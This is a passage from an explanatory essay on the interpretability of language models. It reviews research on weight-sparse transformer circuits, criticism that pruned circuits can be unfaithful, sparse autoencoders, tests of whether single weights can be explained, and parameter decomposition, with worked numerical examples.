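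Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query is 1 and the key is 8 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at 19 other tokens. The opening mark then gets exp(8) ÷ (exp(8) + 19), or 99.4%, of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs 0.994 or −0.994, and the model closes the string with the same kind of mark.

This circuit is close to transparent, because a judge can state the role of each node and how the nodes combine in a single paragraph. Gao and colleagues interpreted this circuit and two others by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. They chose all three because the circuits looked simple.

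The explanation covers only the circuit's role in this one task. The two neurons and the attention head's two channels (one for queries and keys, one for values) have 41 edges, of which 32 play no part in closing quotation marks and presumably matter for other text. Gao and colleagues found that some of the nodes, but not all, also respond to a single concept across the training data. They are still optimistic that someone could have traced this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

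### Counting brackets

Another task is to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another list. The circuit begins with a detector for opening brackets. An attention head with a query near zero attends almost equally to every token so far, so it averages the detector's output over the text, and the model uses this average as a signal of nesting depth. A second head applies a threshold to the signal, and the model closes two brackets if the signal is high enough.

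An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. The numbers in the following table are invented, and a signal above 0.15 leads to two brackets.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Signal | The model closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One, correctly |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two, correctly |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One, wrongly |
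| Simple list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two, wrongly |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then got the model to make them. Long nested lists also fooled dense models of similar ability. Predicting a mistake before anyone has seen it is much better evidence of understanding than a low count. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors did something similar when they used the weight on bathrooms to design apartments that their formula would overprice.

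The bracket circuit is far less isolated than the one for quotation marks: its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The description also omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that take part and have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues removed these by hand as redundant and strengthened two of the remaining signals to compensate. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without data from the task. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string, has seven attention channels with 100 edges, and they call it only partly interpretable.

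To learn what one of these edges does everywhere, a judge would have to look at all kinds of text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* sets out to do this.

### The same count in a larger model

Making a model sparser at a fixed size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. When Gao and colleagues instead kept the number of non-zero weights (the L0 count) fixed and made the model larger, giving those weights more possible positions, both the predictions and the circuits improved. Models with the same L0 count therefore differed in how readable they were, so the count alone can't have determined readability.

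One likely reason is that the larger model has fewer non-zero weights per neuron. A million non-zero weights come to 100 per neuron across 10,000 neurons, but only ten across 100,000. A judge reading one neuron therefore has less to follow, although the whole model has as many non-zero weights and more neurons.

Counting bits would not have identified the better model either. Writing down a sparse model requires recording where its non-zero weights are. For 1,000 weights, this takes about 4,700 bits if there are 10,000 possible places and about 11,400 bits if there are a million. So the model with the smaller circuits takes more bits to write down, though its better predictions offset some of them.

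The study's measures of interpretability conflict. Models with fewer non-zero weights had smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues also tested how well the circuits still worked if each node could take only two values, on or off. Such a node is easier to explain because nobody has to account for how strongly it is on. For a model of a given size, circuits generally did better on this test when more non-zero weights were allowed, though the results were noisy. Gao and colleagues write that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability", which is why they worked through three circuits by hand.

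### What the zeros cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Modern chips get most of their speed from multiplying blocks of numbers at once. Non-zero weights scattered at random don't form blocks, so the chip either multiplies many zeros or uses slower hardware. On Nvidia's H100, the hardware that multiplies blocks is about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models can never match the efficiency of dense ones, and they don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

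The researchers also found it hard to scale the models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. They acknowledge that more capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

They hope instead to use sparse models to study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with *bridges* that translate the activations of one into those of the other. They then changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar edit in another task worked less well. In a later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight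 sparsity*, Gao writes that having to train a special model is a downside, which the group accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

### Whether the circuit is really in the model

A circuit is useful to a judge only if it shows what the whole model does. Drori (2026) argues in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* that the pruning step can produce circuits that don't show this.

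Drori trained small two-layer models on simple stories and repeated the main comparison. On two of three tasks the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and on the third only some did. Drori counted nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues counted edges, so the advantage wasn't merely due to having fewer weights overall, as it was for Zhang's pruned networks. The circuits looked interpretable, but several experiments suggest that they were partly artifacts of the search.

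One experiment tested pruning on a nonsensical task. In the ordinary task, the model should continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and the same sentence about Mia with "she". In the altered task, the right continuations were "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got it right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task needed about ten. Drori finds the difference somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few for a behaviour that the model doesn't have.

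In another case, an attention head in the original model attended to the earlier name to choose the pronoun. In the pruned model, the same head attended to every token equally. It still worked because pruning had kept only values that were large on names and close to zero elsewhere. The pruned circuit therefore does not show how the original head located the name.

Pruning could also change a node's role. One node distinguished questions from statements in a pruned model, but in the original model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question.

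The clearest failure involved prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right answer is "him". Pruning used only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. These methods give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model got 81% of such sentences right, so it must mostly have been matching the first person. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits got the same-gender sentences almost entirely wrong.

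These results make sense if pruning is seen as a second round of training. With 1,000 nodes there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose which to keep, and the search picks whichever does best on the task. Drori cites earlier work in which similar searches found parts of random-weight networks that performed well.

*Layer normalisation*, the step in a transformer that divides activations by their overall size, gives the pruning search another way to succeed. Suppose ten nodes each push by 1 towards "he" and the overall size is 20, so the push after division is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. If pruning keeps just one of the ten and the overall size falls to 2, the push is still 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, so one node appears to have the effect of ten. When Drori held the divisor at its original value, the circuits became much larger. They handled same-gender sentences better in one model but worse in another, so the correction doesn't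 solve the whole problem.

### How much the objection covers

Drori's experiments use smaller models than Gao and colleagues' and don't test their circuits. They also ablate nodes by setting them to zero instead of to their average. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but concedes that circuits found with averages might have been more faithful, though they would have needed about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun. A commenter was surprised, having generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. Drori also says that the results show a flaw in the pruning method and are little evidence about whether training with few non-zero weights is a good idea.

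Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits don't fully meet a stricter standard, under which one should be able to replace any supposedly irrelevant node with a value it takes on some other text. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual combinations of activations should hurt performance much more often than help it. That is probably true of a combination picked at random, but the search selects for the rare ones that help.

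Their bracket circuit has better support because the predicted errors appeared in the full, unpruned model. Drori's pronoun circuits failed that kind of test. It would be good to test such predictions for more of the 20 tasks, since a circuit can have very few edges and still give a wrong prediction for a new prompt.

Another commenter on Drori's post proposed making the test harder by letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate. A circuit would pass only if it worked under the worst choice, so it could no longer rely on a particular set of missing nodes cancelling out.

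The scaling problem can also distort comparisons between models. Zhang limited it by never letting the divisor fall below its value in the full network. Without this limit, agreement between the dense network and its circuits dropped from 0.78 to 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For the networks with 90% of their weights pruned, it dropped only from 0.74 to about 0.70. A comparison without the limit would therefore have made the pruned networks look simpler than they were. Drori suggests checking whether the advantage of weight-sparse models survives a better pruning method. Until someone does, the factor of 16 deserves some caution.

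Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models at several levels of sparsity, with three random starts at each level. According to a later summary, exact claims about circuits could change with the pruning threshold and how finely one compares the results, even when coarser descriptions stayed the same.

### Rewriting a dense model with sparse parts

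*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the weight matrices of a dense model instead of training a sparse model from scratch.

Suppose 100 inputs feed 100 outputs and every input affects every output equally. The matrix has 10,000 non-zero weights. If we insert a unit that adds up the inputs and sends the total to each output, 100 weights into the unit and 100 out of it do the same job. Real matrices are less regular, so one needs many such units and accepts some error. For a matrix W, the method looks for two matrices A and B that

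> minimise the average squared difference between the outputs of W and of A × B, subject to ‖A‖₀ + ‖B‖₀ ≤ K

Each unit between A and B then reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. One can rank these units by their importance for a task and ablate all but the most important.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, and compared the result with a model trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights, 26.8 million. After further adjustment of its non-zero values, the rewritten model had a loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for the model trained from scratch. The rewritten model used less than 1% as much text as the other model, not counting OpenAI's original training text for GPT-2. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally good for their size. On the other two, ablating the circuits of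 the model trained from scratch barely hurt its performance or even improved it, while ablating the rewritten model's circuits still hurt performance.

Yan and colleagues tested only a mild form of sparse training. About a third of the weights in both models were non-zero, compared with one in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest models, and the researchers also turned off the limit on activations. Their method seems to extract small circuits from existing models with little compute, but they haven't shown that these circuits can be as easy to read as the quotation circuit.

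To check whether the zeros were responsible, they also split a matrix into two dense ones that reproduced it exactly. The dense versions needed more edges for the same result, so inserting new units wasn't enough. Of the six highly ranked units they inspected from a number-comparison task, four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements.

Yan and colleagues warn that their circuits are local and not unique. The same matrix can have many sparse rewritings, and the result depends on the data, the starting point and the limit K. So a judge may get different sets of units from the same model, just as the L0 count of a formula depends on how someone writes it.

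### Counting active features instead of weights

*Sparse autoencoders*, a more common tool for reading language models, don't limit the number of weights. They rewrite a network's activations as a sum of learned features:

> activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present in one piece of text. Training keeps most of the f's at zero for any given token. Papers often call the number of non-zero f's "L0". This number can be small even when the autoencoder is very large. With a million features for activations of 2,048 numbers, the autoencoder's two matrices contain about four billion weights, even if only 50 features are active at a time.

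Keeping the number of active features low can make a feature misleading. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" separately, and 100 words in a text refer to animals, ten of them to dogs. An autoencoder that activates both features for dogs and only the "animal" feature for other animals needs 90 × 1 + 10 × 2 = 110 activations. It can reduce this to 100, without changing the sum of the patterns, by adding the "animal" pattern to its "dog" feature and leaving the "animal" feature off whenever a dog appears.

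Researchers call this *feature absorption*. A judge who looks at the texts that activate the "animal" feature most will name it correctly but wrongly expect it to activate on texts about dogs. She might then conclude that the network hasn't learned that a dog is an animal. The pressure for a low count causes the problem, so lowering the count further isn't an obvious remedy.

Autoencoders may also be less necessary than people thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that a dense language model's neurons give as sparse a set of features as an autoencoder does, and they trace circuits through the neurons directly. If this holds widely, neurons that mix several concepts are less of an obstacle to finding small circuits than is usually argued. Some neurons in such a circuit may still have no meaning that a person can name.

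Unfaithful circuits are a risk here too. *Cross-layer transcoders* use learned features to imitate the computation of several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy network whose workings are known. The transcoders replaced multi-step computations with sums of one-step computations that gave the same outputs. If the network computes an intermediate fact and then uses it, a judge reading the transcoder may see only direct links from inputs to output.

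Gao and colleagues also varied the share of activations that their sparse models could keep. Some restriction improved the balance between good predictions and small circuits, but allowing too few activations made it worse again.

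## Testing whether single weights can be explained

A circuit covers only one task, but transparency requires the judge to know a weight's role in any text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, took single non-zero weights from language models and tested whether a short rule could predict where in ordinary text each weight matters.

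### From a weight to a rule

The test runs a model twice on the same text, once intact and once with a single weight set to zero. At every position, it measures how much the two sets of next-token probabilities differ. It keeps the positions with the largest differences, which together make up 90% of the total difference, along with eight tokens of context on each side.

Another language model reads these passages and writes a short rule as a Python function, which returns yes or no for any position in a text. For one weight in the Python model from Gao and colleagues, the rule returns yes when the current token is "import" or "from". The rule-writing model produces 100 candidates for each weight. A program scores them, and the highest-scoring rule becomes the weight's explanation.

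The score compares four versions of the model by their average loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. The losses here are invented:

| Version of the model | Symbol | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | L₀ | 2.340 |
| Weight removed everywhere | L₁ | 2.350 |
| Weight restored only where the rule holds | L₂ | 2.341 |
| Weight restored only where the rule doesn't hold | L₃ | 2.349 |

> recovery = 1 − (L₂ − L₀) ÷ (L₁ − L₀) = 1 − 0.001 ÷ 0.010 = 0.9
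>
> inverse = 1 − (L₃ − L₀) ÷ (L₁ − L₀) = 1 − 0.009 ÷ 0.010 = 0.1
>
> score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse = 0.9

This rule selects the positions responsible for 90% of the weight's effect. Real effects are much smaller than 0.010. Removing the "import" weight raises the loss by 0.00042, and for many weights the change is below 0.000001.

A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of all positions. Without this limit, a rule that holds at every position would get a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. A rule that holds at a share p of positions chosen at random scores about p, so the limit keeps it from scoring much above 0.5.

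In several of the published examples, recovery and inverse add up to almost exactly 1 (0.27 and 0.73, for instance). We would expect this if removing the weight at one position hardly affects the predictions at others. The score is then just the recovery, and almost nothing except the 50% limit excludes vague rules.

The limit also excludes weights that matter almost everywhere, even if they are easy to explain. For example, bathrooms have a weight of 15 in the house formula. If equal numbers of houses have one, two and three bathrooms, removing the weight changes the price by 15, 30 or 45. If the formula's other errors are unrelated to bathrooms, the squared error rises in proportion to 225, 900 and 2,025. The rule "three bathrooms" recovers 64% of this increase, which is too little. "At least two" recovers 93% but covers two thirds of the houses, which is too many. No rule about bathrooms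 alone passes, although most adults could explain how the weight affects the price.

### How many weights pass

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested two sparse models, the Python model (about 1% of weights non-zero) and Drori's story model (about 2%). They compared these with a dense version of Drori's model and with Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. They tested a random sample of the non-zero weights in the layers of neurons.

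With 100 attempts, a rule-writer may find a rule that fits one piece of text by chance. The researchers therefore cut the text into 12 slices, chose each weight's rule on one slice, and scored it again on the others. The strictest rate counts a weight only if its rule's average score on ten new slices is at least 0.75 and clearly distinguishable from the score of an uninformative rule.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new slice | Ten new slices, strict |
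|---|---|---|---|
| Python model, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Story model, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, 12 to 31% of weights have a single short description, but that range matches none of these columns. The introduction's figure of up to 20 to 30% covers only weights with a large effect on the loss. The strict rates of about 10% and 15% are better to quote for non-zero weights in general.

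The strict test widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models because scores in dense models depend more on the choice of text. In the sparse models, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights remained after the researchers subtracted the variation from one slice of text to another. In Pythia-70m, only 47% remained, so about half of the apparent differences between its weights were noise.

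The size of a weight's effect also matters. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the strict test. The dense models have hardly any weights with effects that large, and the sample from Pythia-70m had none. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models also do better among weights with similar effects, so effect size can't fully explain their advantage. But small effects are harder to measure, and some weights may fail because the text was too short to give a steady score.

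Even in the better of the two sparse models, 85% of the non-zero weights remain unexplained under the strict test. The paper concludes that the great majority of parameters in these models can be explained, but this is true only if the zeros count as explained. In a model with 99% zeros, explaining 15% of the remaining weights raises the explained share from 99% to 99.15%.

The zeros leave a judge with less to explain. Per million possible weights, the sparse version of the story model has about 20,000 non-zero weights, of which about 18,000 remain unexplained. The dense version has about 985,000 unexplained weights. But 18,000 is still far too many for a person to work through.

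### Nine weights into one neuron

One neuron in the Python model responds mainly to numbers, so someone looking only at its activations would call it a digit detector. It has nine non-zero input weights, each with its own rule. Some weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers, while a few have more general rules. A judge can therefore see how the weights produce the neuron's response, which the label "digits" does not show.

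The weights of a neuron that responds to verbs of speech in the sparse story model are harder to explain. The neuron has 86 non-zero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects, because removing any of the other 66 changed too little to measure. Six of the 20 raise the activation at words such as "said" and "whispered". Three lower it at words such as "thought" and "believed", and one lowers it at "would" and "could". Seven affect it at punctuation, and the last three follow narrower rules, including one for the word "as".

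The label "speech verbs" would miss that the neuron actively excludes verbs of thinking. But the rule for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27, so this weight fails the test. Its description looks plausible mainly because it fits its neighbours' descriptions.

### What a rule leaves out

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. The judge can know that a weight matters at "import" without knowing which next tokens it makes more likely. She can look up its sign and the two places it connects, but she also needs to know what the quantities there stand for, just as she had to know what "roof age" meant to interpret the −3.

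Removing one weight at a time can also miss the importance of weights that can substitute for each other. If either of two weights is enough for the model to close a quotation correctly, removing just one changes nothing, so both look unimportant.

Some weights do things that the rules can't express. Most rules check a single token, and the longer ones rarely check more than two or three neighbouring tokens. One weight stops the Python model from closing a quotation too early. When rules could check only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. When they could also check the eight preceding tokens, the best one scored 0.83. Neither version could explain a weight that matters whenever a phrase refers to a person, since a short Python function can't recognise such phrases.

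### A language model as the judge

The results also depend on which language model writes the rules. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used Gemini 3 Flash for the main results and repeated the test on the same weights with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The share of weights that reached a score of 0.75 differed by up to about 30 percentage points and was higher with stronger language models. The ranking of the four models whose weights were tested stayed the same.

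A better rule-writer can raise the rate of explained weights without any change to the weights themselves. Leblanc and Germain's point that transparency depends on the judge therefore applies even when the judge is software. The rates are a lower bound on what someone could explain, and the difference between sparse and dense models is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

This judge also does a different job from the one in Leblanc and Germain's definition. It sees passages of text, not the weights, and proposes a pattern, and a program checks whether the pattern fits. The check is stricter than asking a person whether an explanation sounds right, but it doesn't show that a person who reads the rules could predict what the model will do. The apartment-price experiments are a reason to test that separately, since people in them often failed to use a formula that was on the screen.

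### Splitting weights into components

In a dense network, single weights may be the wrong things to explain. In *parameter decomposition*, researchers rewrite the weights as a sum of *components* and try to explain those instead. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues set three goals for this in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). The components should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each component should be simple.

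The smallest example is a network that compresses five inputs into two numbers and then estimates the inputs from those numbers. Its weight matrix has two rows and a column for each input. Usually only a few inputs are nonzero. If only the third is nonzero, the network multiplies the other columns by zero during compression, and they hardly affect the estimates. The natural components are therefore five matrices, each with one column of the original and zeros elsewhere.

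To find such components, Braun and colleagues start with arbitrary ones and adjust them. For each input, their attribution-based method estimates how much every component contributed to the output. It then runs the network with only the top few and penalises any difference from the original output. The user has to choose how many to keep. The method also needs a lot of memory, because each component takes up as much as the whole network.

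Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the pieces smaller. Each piece is a matrix of the form

> entry in row i, column j = uᵢ × vⱼ

so it measures its input along one direction, v, and writes the result along one direction, u. A small extra network predicts how important each piece is for a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and, in outline, minimises

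> difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights
>
> + a × change in the output caused by the random multipliers
>
> + b × total importance of the pieces

where a and b set how much the last two parts count. If g is 1, the piece stays intact. If g is 0, it may be removed completely, partly or not at all, and the output should stay the same in each case. Training can therefore lower a piece's importance to 0 without a penalty elsewhere only when the network really doesn't need the piece for that input.

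On the network with five inputs, this method could use up to 20 pieces and used five, one for each column. The comparison below gives the average cosine similarity between each true column and its best-matching piece (1 means the same direction), and the ratio of their sizes, which should also be 1.

| Network | Method | Cosine similarity | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 numbers | Attribution-based | 0.998 | 0.893 |
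| 5 inputs, 2 numbers | Stochastic | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 numbers | Attribution-based | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 inputs, 10 numbers | Stochastic | 1.000 | 1.010 |

### Whether the components belong to the network

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim prefer raw weights partly because they require no further training. A learned component may reflect either the network's computation or the objective of the decomposition method used to find it.

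A slightly larger toy network, with 50 neurons that appear to compute 100 separate functions, shows how this can happen. The attribution-based method split its output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function. The stochastic method found a single block of 50 pieces that always work together. Bushnaq and colleagues blame the older result on a badly chosen number of components to keep. But their own method also splits the block into roughly one piece per function if b is too large, although the user can tell from the rise in output errors that something is wrong. The right answer for this network is also in doubt. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* reports that the network's apparent advantage comes from an unintended mixing of its inputs and vanishes when the mixing is removed.

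In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) later applied the method to a small language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 main weight matrices into 9,972 active pieces, of which the model needs an average of 205 to process a token. With only the needed pieces switched on, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

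A decomposition can have few active components and still explain nothing about the network. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a decomposition with one component for each training text. Each component reproduces the network's output on its own text, where all the others count as unimportant. Every prediction then needs only one component, but the decomposition is just a lookup table. To exclude such solutions, they require the output to stay the same when any combination of the unimportant components is switched back on, including combinations that an adversary picks to change the output the most.

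Their decomposition meets this requirement only in part. After the adversary had taken 20 steps to improve its choice, the predictions had changed moderately, and after 160 steps they were nothing like the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete resistance would be too strict, because an adversary can combine tiny, irrelevant effects into a large one, but they don't know how much resistance is enough. More encouragingly, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when they varied the number available from half to four times the usual amount, whereas a lookup table would have kept growing.

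Each piece is also far larger than a single weight. In this model, a piece consists of either 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so the 205 pieces for one token contain at least 300,000 numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a piece is.

Repeating a decomposition from a different random start is another way to check for artefacts. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that two full decompositions of this language model had average cosine similarities of only 0.48 for the directions the pieces write to and 0.51 for those they read from. Unrelated directions in a network of this size would usually score close to 0, so the two runs had something in common, but a judge would have read noticeably different pieces in each.

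Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose into pieces only the weights that a network uses for chosen inputs, and leave the rest as one large remainder. Their two inputs were "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers almost always continue with "np" and "pd". Two runs from different starting points agreed closely on these inputs, especially in the directions that the pieces read from.

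They then tried a stronger test on a larger model with 12 layers. They took two pairs of pieces, each with one piece specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the directions that the two pieces in each pair write to. The edited model continued "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. Training had never rewarded the pieces for behaving this way when swapped, so this is good evidence that the pieces correspond to something in the network, though the test covered only these two pairs.

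Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that short memorised phrases are an easy case. They also warn that a network may have several mechanisms for the same task, so the decomposition can reproduce the output with one of them and leave the others in the remainder. A judge who read only the pieces would not know the others existed.
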